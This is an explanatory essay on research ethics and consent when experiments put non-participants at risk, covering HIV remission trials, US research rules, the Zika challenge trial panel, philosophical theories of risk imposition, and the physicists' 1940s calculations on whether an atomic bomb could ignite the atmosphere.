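# Consent and risk to third parties in experiments that expose whole populations

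## What research rules say about people who never enrolled

Some experiments put people at risk who never agreed to take part. The best-known cases are nuclear weapons tests, particle colliders, laboratory work that makes pathogens more dangerous, releases of genetically modified mosquitoes, outdoor trials of solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight), and the training and release of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Nobody can say how large the risk is in several of these cases. But most of the rules about consent come from medical research, where the same problem occurs on a much smaller scale.

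In 2014 a woman in France caught HIV from her partner, a volunteer in a trial of a therapeutic vaccine, which is meant to strengthen the immune response of people who already have the virus. To test the vaccine, the researchers stopped his antiretroviral drugs and watched for the virus to return. According to *HIV-positive participant in vaccine study passes virus to sexual partner*, a report by the HIV news service aidsmap, it returned within a month, and at about that time the woman developed a fever, joint pain and a rash. Her strain closely matched his. The exact route remained uncertain because the couple reported only oral sex, which doctors do not usually consider risky. The researchers had advised using condoms, and the woman had come along to study visits. In 2019 aidsmap reported a second case, from a trial in Barcelona, in which the route was clear.

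The man was a research subject, a person enrolled in a study. The rules normally require a subject's informed consent, which is permission given freely by someone who understands the risks and can refuse. They also require approval from an ethics review board, which American regulations call an institutional review board, or IRB. The woman was a third party, someone the experiment put at risk without enrolling her. Research ethicists also call third parties "bystanders" or "non-subjects".

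Some HIV remission trials expose participants' sexual partners to risk by design, because participants stop taking the drugs that suppress the virus. In *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption*, Eyal and Deeks (2019) explain that the risk to partners can stay small if researchers restart the drugs as soon as they detect virus. But a trial that looks for lasting control of the virus has to delay restarting them, perhaps through weeks of high virus levels, because the immune system may need that long to respond. In one experiment on macaques, restarting treatment at the first rebound would have hidden the success that came later. The more ambitious trial is therefore more dangerous for partners. Eyal and Deeks add that partners normally aren't told about the risk, don't always get preventive drugs or monitoring, and don't stand to benefit directly.

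### How consent became the rule for subjects

American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947, in their judgment on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Its first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent essential. The Code also bars any experiment where there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps where the physicians running it also serve as subjects (quoted in Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials*). Later codes mostly kept the consent requirement and dropped the limit on risk. Research regulations around the world now put no cap on the risks a consenting adult may accept (Segal and Wendler, 2024, *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*), although most review committees do refuse some studies as too dangerous. Because this system relies so heavily on consent,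 it offers little protection to people who are never asked for it.

The Belmont Report of 1979, written by a US national commission, supplied the principles behind American research regulation. It followed the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed syphilis in Black men for decades without treating them. The commission based consent on respect for persons, the idea that people should decide for themselves what happens to them.

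The Belmont Report says that research can affect subjects' families and society at large, but that risks and benefits to the immediate subject "will normally carry special weight". Both passages are quoted in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a set of recommendations from SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections. The same document notes that from 1975 the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from the Tuskegee men. The harm to families was therefore on record before the Belmont Report came out.

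### Where the Common Rule loses sight of third parties

The Common Rule is the main US regulation on human subjects research. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first published it in 1991. Fifteen other departments and agencies adopted it, and they and HHS revised it heavily in 2017. *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes its main tools as review by an institutional review board (IRB), informed consent and the equitable selection of subjects. The rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. It does not cover private research without such involvement.

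HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Whether an activity meets this definition depends on its purpose, not on its danger to anyone. The text also excludes some activities, including authorised operational activities in support of defence or other national security missions. Each agency determines which activities fall under this exclusion.

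The rules define a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator uses. A person the study could injure is not a subject if the investigator neither obtains nor uses their information or samples. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) describes an example from a federal workshop, in which a university wants to test recycled wastewater in the showers and toilets of some dormitory rooms. The residents enrol, consent, receive compensation and are told not to drink the water or brush their teeth with it, but their visitors are not warned.

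*How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* rejects the idea of closing this gap by counting the visitor, or the HIV volunteer's partner, as a subject. It argues that being at risk from someone else's participation is different from being studied, and that protections for partners should not depend on pretending that it is the same. That seems right as a reading of the rule, but protection then has to come from elsewhere in the text, which contains little that could provide it.

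Before it approves a study, an IRB must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), it must also weigh those risks against the benefits to subjects and "the importance of the knowledge" that the study may yield. This comparison is lopsided because it includes the value of knowledge, which mostly benefits people outside the study, but only includes risks to subjects. The board should also leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, so it does not consider harm that somebody might later do with a study's results.

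People who are not subjects appear once, in a clause about paperwork. Institutions must have written procedures for promptly reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others". The clause applies after something has gone wrong, and it gives the board no duty to reduce the risk to "others" beforehand. (A separate part of the HHS regulations does protect fetuses in research on pregnant women.)

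### What the advisory committee recommended

SACHRP addressed this gap in March 2022. It found that many IRBs already routinely considered risks to third parties without a clear mandate, and it recommended that all IRBs identify these risks and seek to minimise them. The duty would apply only to risks above minimal risk, which the Common Rule defines as the level of harm or discomfort that people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. It would not cover increased traffic around a clinic, for example.

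Above that line, the committee proposed four measures: probability, magnitude, foreseeability and causal proximity. Probability is how likely the harm is, and magnitude is how bad it would be. A harm is foreseeable if researchers could have anticipated it. An improbable harm can still be foreseeable, while one that has never occurred and that earlier studies gave no way to predict is unforeseeable, even if it later proves common. Causal proximity is how directly the harm results from the research. If a deliberately infected volunteer infects a relative at home, the relative's illness is a proximate harm, but a bad reaction to an unusual drug given for that illness is not.

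SACHRP applied the same test to social harm. A study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders might stigmatise their families, and a board should try to prevent that. But the board should ignore the possibility that politicians would use the findings to justify surveillance of such families. The committee kept the exclusion of long-range effects and called it a useful boundary. A board of local volunteers and specialists would understandably want one, but this boundary depends on how contingent a harm is, so it can exclude enormous harms.

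SACHRP did not ask for third parties' consent either. It said that review boards may consider ways to inform them, or may decide that doing so is impracticable. Guidance in other countries sometimes goes further. Under the Australian national statement, which SACHRP quotes, committees reviewing animal-to-human transplants should consider unknown risks to public safety, including the chance of a catastrophic infection that spreads to people outside the study.

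### The Zika panel and the near-zero standard

An independent panel had given a stricter answer five years earlier. In 2016 two US government research institutes received a proposal for a human challenge trial, which would infect healthy volunteers with Zika virus to study a vaccine. The institutes convened the panel, led by the bioethicist Seema Shah, and it reported in February 2017.

The panel judged the known risks of Zika infection to volunteers comparable to those of early drug trials in healthy people, though it stressed how much remained uncertain. The gravest known risk was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse, at roughly one or two cases per 10,000 infections. The panel worried more about third parties, because Zika spreads through mosquitoes and sex and can damage the fetal brain during pregnancy. Estimates of the risk of microcephaly, an abnormally small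 head, after infection in the first trimester ran from 1 percent to 13 percent, and one Brazilian study found abnormalities of some kind in 55 percent of first-trimester infections. Nobody knew how long a volunteer would stay infectious. Researchers had found the virus in semen 93 days after infection, while most challenge trials confine volunteers for no more than ten days.

Shah and colleagues gave several reasons for protecting third parties especially strongly. Third parties have usually not consented, and some, such as children, could not give valid consent. The research staff may not know who they are, and they themselves may not know that they are in danger. The panel also worried about public trust, because people react more strongly to risks they did not choose.

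The panel then compared the proposal with trials that ethics boards already accept. Researchers who infect volunteers with malaria or dengue can keep them isolated until they test negative, which nearly eliminates the danger to others. The panel adopted the same standard, concluding that risks to third parties "are only reasonable if they can be reduced to near-zero". It based this standard on what comparable trials had achieved and did not attach a figure to it. Researchers must show before they begin that harm to others is unlikely.

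The panel considered enrolling only women, even though the virus harms fetuses. Researchers can test a female volunteer for pregnancy, counsel her and seek her consent, but they can't do any of this for a male volunteer's girlfriend if they have never met her. Enrolling only women would therefore shift much of the risk from people who had not consented to those who had.

The panel concluded that the trial could be ethical in principle but should not go ahead at that time. The near-zero standard was one obstacle. In an account published by The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, panel members also stressed that the trial had no clear social value then, since plans to test vaccines in the field were already under way and deliberate infection might not have sped them up enough.

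### Making somebody responsible

The panel members came to think that the problem was larger than Zika. *Contentious risks demand a new approach*, a 2018 commentary in *Science* by Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, proposed a new kind of review to settle such questions in advance. "The problem is that no one is on the hook", Shah said in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*. Researchers, funders and IRBs each had some discretion over these questions, but none had a duty to settle them.

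Under the proposal, the agencies that fund research would screen applications for either substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, or contentious risk combined with a benefit to society that depends heavily on circumstances. A small group of ethicists, scientists, clinicians, policy experts and patient representatives, drawn from a national database, would then judge the study's merit and the precautions it needed, and the agency would publish their opinion. The plan relies on the funder being somewhat independent of the experimenter, which is not the case when a company or a government pays for its own experiment.

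SACHRP later proposed giving the job to IRBs instead, within limits. Neither idea has become a binding rule. Steel (2026) confirms in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that US standards still set no specific limit on the risks researchers may impose on nonparticipants and do not require their consent. Philosophers disagree about whether imposing a risk on people requires their consent, but few would defend making that requirement depend on whether anyone collected their data.

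### Beyond the clinical trial

All of these rules and proposals were written with something like a hospital study in mind, where a third party can often avoid exposure. The French volunteer's partner could have insisted on condoms or kept her distance for the twelve weeks of the planned pause, and a visitor can leave the dormitory. But people cannot leave the atmosphere, and someone living under a cloud of fallout has no equivalent of a subject's right to withdraw.

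The number of people exposed also matters. At the 2021 workshop, the bioethicist Nir Eyal cited the nuclear tests in French Polynesia, which exposed nearly 125,000 residents to excessive radiation. None of them was a research subject or had consented. The Zika panel's precautions depended on distinguishing a few infectious volunteers from everybody else. This isn't possible when an experiment exposes a whole population. Asking each person for consent also becomes impractical, which is one reason some ethicists want communities to authorise releases of modified animals as a group. Even the Nuremberg exception for physicians who share the danger becomes odd here, because an experiment that endangers everyone always endangers the experimenters.

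The Zika panel had only wide ranges to work with, but it could name the laboratory work that would narrow them, which was growing live virus from body fluids. Some of the larger experiments carry an unquantifiable risk, one whose probability or worst outcome nobody can estimate on evidence that informed people accept, and no obvious study would settle the matter. The two American standards treat such a risk in opposite ways. The near-zero standard counts ignorance against the experimenter, who cannot show that other people are safe. Under SACHRP's test, reviewers do not consider harms that nobody could foresee, so the people exposed to those harms bear the risk.

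## Whether putting someone at risk requires their consent

A simple moral view would close the gap in the research rules by requiring consent from everyone an experiment endangers, whether or not the researchers collect data about them. The view rests on an ordinary idea of consent, which Segal and Wendler describe as a power to waive a right. A householder who invites a guest in permits an entry that would otherwise be trespass, and nobody else can give that permission. If people have a right not to be endangered by others, presumably only they can waive it.

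Medicine already requires consent from patients and research subjects before putting them at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this requirement gives a single person with no expertise a veto, even against the judgment of many physicians. The veto doesn't usually stop research, because a researcher can replace a volunteer who refuses. But an experiment that exposes a whole town can't leave out a resident who objects.

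### The veto problem

Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that somebody there will die. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) notes that if imposing a risk required actual consent, any resident could forbid the drive. The driver could in turn forbid the resident to heat a house with coal, since the smoke is bad for other people's health. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates".

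Requiring consent from everyone affected would also obstruct research. Steel observes that nearly every clinical trial has some effect on outsiders, even if it only makes parking harder near the clinic. Subjects may withdraw at any time, so a third party with the same rights could stop a trial halfway through.

Steel also gives an example in which the veto is impossible to honour. A man lives above another tenant. Going for a drive would very slightly raise a pedestrian's risk of death, while staying at home would very slightly raise the risk that his floor will collapse and kill the tenant below. He has to do one or the other, and both people might refuse, so they can't both have a right to stop him.

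One fix is to require consent only when the probability of harm exceeds some limit. Hansson borrows an objection from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. People who believe in strong rights usually think that stealing even a penny violates them. They recognise no minimum size of harm, so it's hard to see how they could justify a minimum probability. Hansson grants that a small chance of a large harm is different from a small harm, but he finds nothing in theories of rights that would set the limit.

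Another repair replaces actual consent with hypothetical consent, meaning what people would accept in a fair negotiation. But people decide differently under risk. Some look mainly at the worst possible outcome and others at the average result, and according to Hansson, nobody has shown that they would agree.

A third option is to let the group decide. A community can set speed limits and building codes, even though no individual pedestrian can forbid a particular driver to pass. Steel finds this much more plausible than an individual veto, although he denies that researchers normally need the community's permission beyond what the law requires.

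Hansson rejects actual consent as a criterion for a complex society. In 2006 he gave further reasons why informed consent does not carry over from single patients to groups, such as everyone affected by an engineering project. One is that nobody can say precisely who belongs to the group. The more important one, in his view, is that the public is asked for consent after somebody has drawn up the proposal, so it can accept or refuse the proposal but has no part in working out the alternatives. He thought informed consent could still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

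People often object to the purpose of a technology as well as its dangers. In *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) finds that patients rarely dispute the aim of treatment, which is to make them well. By contrast, opponents of new mobile phone masts in the 2000s called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". A consent form about radiation would not have addressed that complaint. Asveld recommends a more extensive procedure for technology than for medicine, but one that gives each individual less authority to decide the outcome.

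### A fair system of risk-taking

If nobody has a veto, the obvious alternative is to go ahead whenever the total benefits exceed the total risks. But this allows some people to bear the risks for others' benefit. Hansson's example is a polluting factory that enriches Sweden as a whole while its neighbours carry all of the health risk and receive little of the money.

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, seeks a middle position that starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right holds unless something overrides it, and his 2004 paper works out in stages what could do so.

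A rule that accepts a risk only if the exposed person gets a greater benefit from it would protect a factory's neighbours. It would also ban most driving, because a stranger's car journey doesn't benefit the people it endangers. Hansson therefore allows for reciprocity. If everyone may drive, each person bears a risk from the others and gains the freedom to impose the same risk on them.

People also trade risks of different kinds. Someone may live near a factory whose product they never use, and use a product from a distant factory that pollutes someone else's air. Hansson widens the rule again to permit such exchanges, so that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. But this version would still permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be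 outside society. He therefore adds a fairness condition, and under the final rule a risk is acceptable only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking" from which the exposed person benefits.

Hansson's rule requires an experimenter to justify exposing the particular person put at risk, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith. A benefit to somebody else is not enough, whereas ordinary risk-benefit analysis requires only that the total benefit exceed the total risk.

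Hansson's rule is attractive for cars and factories, where the same people face the same risks for years and the gains and losses have time to even out. It is harder to apply to a single experiment. If a weapons test makes a whole country more secure but exposes one valley to fallout, the valley's residents must get their fair share of benefits some other way, and someone has to check that they do. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and does not say who should check, but an experimenter who alone decides that the system is fair is judging their own conduct.

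### Using people and endangering them

Research subjects can refuse the risks of a study, even if third parties cannot. Steel reports the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch's observation that this difference is hard to reconcile with the moral equality of the two groups. An infection is just as serious for someone who never enrolled in the study as for someone who did.

Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, argue that the principles behind protections for human subjects should apply to any research that threatens public health, even when the people at risk are not subjects. They write about experiments that make influenza strains more dangerous in order to study them. Such experiments may involve no human subjects, in which case the usual protections do not apply, even though an accident could start a pandemic.

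Barker and Polcrack had questioned the same line in 2001. They were writing about xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people, which could in the worst case release a new virus into the population. The patient consents to the transplant, but the virus could spread to people who have not consented. Several other writers on transplants proposed that the community should consent as well.

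Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, defends the opposing argument that research uses its subjects but not bystanders. Researchers need subjects to learn anything and put them at risk as a means to that end, while bystanders face danger only as a side effect. Walen concludes that consent is "more often unnecessary" for bystanders, even when the risks are similar and substantial.

In the French HIV trial, for example, the researchers needed to observe the volunteer's returning virus. They learned nothing they wanted to know from his partner's infection, and the study would have gone better without it. Many people think it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, although philosophers have had trouble explaining why. The argument also weakens when researchers follow up the people they have exposed. If scientists monitor a population after a release and publish the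 results, the exposure has become useful to them, and the people exposed start to look like research subjects.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson draw mainly on the Nuremberg Code's conditions other than consent: the research must promise results for the good of society, "unprocurable by other methods", and the risk must be in proportion to the humanitarian benefit. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the debate, explains that reviewers would have to compare a dangerous study with safer ones and count only the extra benefit. Walen could accept all of this, since his argument concerns when researchers need permission and does not justify pointless or excessive risk.

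It also leaves open how much risk a person may face without agreeing to it. American research rules usually allow only minimal risk to subjects who can't consent. Accident law is looser and lets people impose any risk that is reasonable in the circumstances. The near-zero standard the Zika panel applied to third parties is much closer to the research rules.

### Judging a risk before and after the outcome

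Contractualism is a moral theory that requires acts to be justifiable to each person without giving everyone a veto. T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his account, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle because of what it would do to them, but they cannot reasonably reject it if somebody else would have a stronger objection to the alternative.

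Contractualists usually compare these objections one person at a time instead of adding them up, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. This explains why a majority may not sacrifice one person for small gains to each of its members. But Scanlon's formula does not settle what people object to when an act only risks harm. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes the two main answers. On the ex ante view, people's objections are based on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while on the ex post view they are based on what actually happens to them.

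*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view with an example in which a million children will die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save them all but leaves each with a lasting disability. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die. If the disability is bad enough, the risky vaccine gives every child better prospects, and a parent who cared only about their own child would choose it. The ex ante view therefore permits it. On the ex post view, the risky vaccine is wrong because each child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child would have about the disability.

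This seems to support Frick, but critics question what the ex ante view implies about a third vaccine, which fully protects 999,000 children and is certain to fail in 1,000 whose names the doctors know. The death toll is the same as with the risky vaccine, but the ex ante view rules this one out because the 1,000 can object to certain death. The critics doubt that knowing the names should matter so much, and Suikkanen counts this among the view's main problems.

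A worse problem for the ex ante view is that it seems to permit experiments almost everyone would call monstrous. One example is a rule that lets doctors choose a few people by lottery and perform lethal research on them to cure a disease that threatens everyone. Before the draw, the rule improves each person's chance of survival, so nobody seems to have grounds to reject it. Frick replies that each step of such a plan must be justifiable when someone takes it. Once the lottery has picked a person, the doctors can't justify killing that person by pointing to odds that no longer apply.

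The two views also differ on what people are owed after they are harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view is defective because it cannot explain why society owes compensation to people hurt by useful but risky activities. On that view, if the risk was fair to people when it was imposed, they have no further complaint when it harms them, which does seem an odd thing to tell the family of a dead child.

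Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. On this view, a person can object to years of danger even if they are never injured.

### A one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people

Suppose an experiment gives each of the world's 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, roughly the risk of driving a few hundred kilometres. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, but that could mean either that about 8,000 people will almost certainly die or that there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone will.

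In one experiment, the risks are independent, which means that one person's death doesn't make anyone else's more likely. About 8,000 people will then die. Because so many people are exposed, the total will almost certainly fall between 7,700 and 8,300, and there is practically no chance that everyone will survive. In the other experiment, the risk is shared, so either everyone lives or everyone dies. There is a one in a million chance that all 8 billion people die, and otherwise nobody is hurt.

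Standard risk analysis multiplies probability by severity, so it gives the two experiments the same score. Hansson explains that this method works when chance evens out over many events. For example, if a compulsory seat belt law cuts expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, the law will save about 100 people a year. The method fails for an event that happens only once, because there is nothing to average over. Hansson adds that some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are too large to average out even if every human decision followed the same rule.

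The ex ante view does not distinguish between the two experiments either. Each person faces the same chance of death in both, and so has the same complaint. If the benefit to each person is worth a one-in-a-million risk, both experiments are permissible.

On the ex post view, the independent experiment is wrong unless the benefit to some individual is comparable to a life, since otherwise around 8,000 people will have died so that others could have something less important. The shared experiment is a harder case for this view. If only actual victims can complain, there will almost certainly be none, so an experiment that might have killed everyone counts as less objectionable than one that kills 8,000.

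Ex post contractualists can avoid this result by considering the full outcome regardless of its probability, which is how Zameska understands their view. The shared experiment is then impermissible, but so is driving, unless they add some allowance for reasonable precautions. Because they compare complaints one at a time, they still can't say that 8 billion deaths are worse than 8,000. Suikkanen's compromise gives everyone an objection to living under the shared risk, but each objection is small, and his view also doesn't add them together.

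Most people would say that the shared experiment carries an additional threat, because it could end all families and institutions at once and prevent any later generation from existing. Comparing one person's chance of death with another's leaves this out. Counting it requires either adding up losses across people, which contractualists generally avoid, or giving independent weight to the survival of humanity.

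Under Hansson's fair-system rule, the demand for equity doesn't rule out the shared experiment, because a risk that falls on everyone equally is as fair as a risk can be. But applying the rule also involves looking at the whole practice. A thousand shared experiments of this kind would carry about one chance in a thousand of killing everyone, even if each looked acceptable alone. A government could compensate the families of 8,000 victims, but after the shared disaster nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

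### Risks without a number

In the example, somebody knows the odds. This is often realistic for independent risks, because researchers can count deaths among people already exposed, but nobody can estimate the odds of human extinction this way.

In some cases, a number such as "one in a million" would describe how confident the experts are, rather than a chance in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives the example of someone who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous. That person is uncertain, but there is no risk of poisoning because the snakes have no poison. A feared physical disaster may be similar. If the laws of nature rule it out, the experiment was always safe, and if they don't, it may never have been.

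In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between "risk", where people can measure the chances, as with the throw of a die or the number of fires an insurer expects, and "uncertainty", where they can't. Hansson thinks that strictly measurable risk is found almost only in textbook examples with coins and dice, and that elsewhere people adopt a probability because they couldn't otherwise cope with everything they don't know. Experts can also be wrong, and for a member of the public that possibility may be a large part of the danger.

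Even when a danger leaves records, its effects can be too small to detect. Hansson estimates that studies of disease in populations reliably detect an increase in risk only when it is at least about 10 percent. Roughly one person in ten dies of a common disease such as lung cancer or coronary disease, so an exposure could kill one more person in a hundred without being detected. Yet the usual proposals for an acceptable risk of death are one in 100,000 or one in a million. A study that finds no harm may therefore fall far short of showing that the risk is acceptable.

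If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, consent to the risk cannot be fully informed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fully informed consent requires that the person has received full disclosure and understood it, and researchers cannot disclose an estimate that doesn't exist. People can still agree to a risk knowing that researchers cannot estimate it, as the first volunteers for a new drug do to some extent. But they cannot weigh the danger against the benefit, which is much of the purpose of disclosure.

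Segal and Wendler argue that an adult's consent cannot make it permissible for researchers to impose a 50 percent risk of death on that person for other people's benefit. People make mistakes about their own interests, and on the whole they are better off without the power to authorise something so dangerous. If that is right, somebody has to check whether a study exceeds the limit on the risk that consent can justify, which requires an estimate of the risk. So even if everyone in the world consented to an experiment whose risk could not be quantified, their consent might not settle whether it was permissible.

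### The precautionary principle

Many people respond to uncertainty with some version of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a lack of scientific proof is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger. Hansson explains the motive. Science keeps errors out of the textbooks by putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that something exists. But a government that waited for the same standard of proof before acting on a suspected poison would leave people exposed to it.

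The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the principle more exact in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He started from maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurd as a general rule, since it would keep people from crossing the road. Following John Rawls, Gardiner limited it to cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face outcomes nobody could accept if they chose another option. He added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that merely imagining a disaster is not enough to justify stopping a project.

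Experiments with unquantifiable risks clearly meet the condition about probabilities. The condition about gains is much harder to satisfy, because someone who expects an experiment to produce a vaccine or cheap energy cares a great deal about the gain, and may be dying for lack of it. Gardiner's rule fits best where the exposed people already have tolerable lives and the experiment offers them only a modest improvement.

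The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids every option, including inaction. For example, a regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them to their disease. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some dangers. Steel's tenant faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because either going out or staying in might kill someone.

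Perry (2024) finds a similar omission in American accident law. Under the Hand formula, courts compare the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Perry objects that courts usually count only the burden on the person who takes the precaution, although precautions can expose other people to new risks or deprive them of benefits.

The objection is weaker against Gardiner's version than against the strong one. His rule applies only when the worst outcome of the cautious option is tolerable. If stopping an experiment could also lead to catastrophe, the rule does not apply, which limits its use but does not make it contradictory. Sunstein himself accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also considered the costs and dangers of those precautions.

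Harms and missed benefits may not count equally. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating argues that avoiding harm takes priority because harm damages people's autonomy, their control over their own lives. This would justify stricter precautions than cost-benefit analysis supports, and Keating notes that American safety law often requires them already. On this view, deaths that an experiment might cause count for more than deaths it might prevent. But someone still has to decide whether the feared disaster is realistic enough to count, and the people best able to judge that are usually the ones who want to run the experiment.

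## Calculating the chance of destroying the world: the first atomic bomb and particle colliders

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether it could ignite the atmosphere. An atomic bomb releases energy through fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Teller worried that the heat might make light nuclei in the air fuse, which also releases energy. If each fusion set off others, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth.

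J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon took charge of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train halfway across the country to discuss the risk of igniting the air with his superior, Arthur Compton. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the two men concluded that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did a calculation and thought the chance was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule out ignition. They tested the first bomb, in a test code-named Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The air did not ignite, but fallout drifted over people who lived nearby.

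### Energy gained and energy lost

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The report is dated August 1946, a year after Trinity, so nobody can have relied on it when deciding to go ahead. Writers often miss this. For example, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) says the project overrode the doubts in the report's last paragraph by testing. The broader point may still hold, since the physicists probably knew no more in 1945 than in 1946.

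Where they were unsure, the three authors chose the more dangerous assumption. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei break up more easily than oxygen's. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the most energetic likely result is a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which together carry off 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The authors assumed that every fusion released this much. Nuclei repel each other, and many collisions don't lead to fusion, but the authors had no measurements, so they assumed that any two that touched would fuse.

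They then worked out how much energy would be lost. The new particles collide with other nuclei and heat them, and the nuclei gradually pass some of the heat to electrons. Hot electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and this energy escapes because air is transparent to these X-rays. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats each new layer of air faster than radiation cools it.

The authors called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". The reaction dies out if this ratio is above 1. They found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature but fell as the air got hotter. In a passage that Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, they called it "disquieting" that the factor dropped to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV.

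A factor of 1.6 is a small safety margin, but it applies only at 10 MeV, a temperature of about 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, where the losses exceed the gains by far more. The hot region would also have to be large, because alpha particles travel about 57 metres through the air before they give up their energy and would escape from a smaller fireball. Heating a ball of air that size to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of plutonium, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms. In such a large ball, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons and carry away even more energy.

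The authors still ended by mentioning a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable".

Others later did that work. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments appear in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, says that Teller had another group redo the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and that it reached essentially the same conclusion. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, physicists used a new accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke, they fuse less readily than the 1946 report assumed. The measurements confirmed that Trinity could never have ignited the atmosphere, but they came years after the test. One of the experimenters, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for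 security reasons nobody had told him directly why the data mattered. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

### Where "three in a million" comes from

Compton told the novelist Pearl S. Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved greater than about three in a million. Buck reported this in a 1959 magazine article, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", she wrote, and the work went on. Many retellings give Compton's limit as the chance of ignition, though the estimate was supposedly a little below it.

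No known calculation produced such an estimate. The 1946 report contains no probability, and the physicist Adrian Kent found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have yielded one. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the estimate through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large" (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). Bethe had told Horgan in 1991 that Compton never saw the calculations. Later writers have also distorted the number. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it as the scientists' estimate, and Horgan gives it as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller.

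The three-in-a-million figure is therefore worthless as a probability, but it is better evidence of what Compton was willing to risk. Kent points out that Compton never corrected the article, though it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

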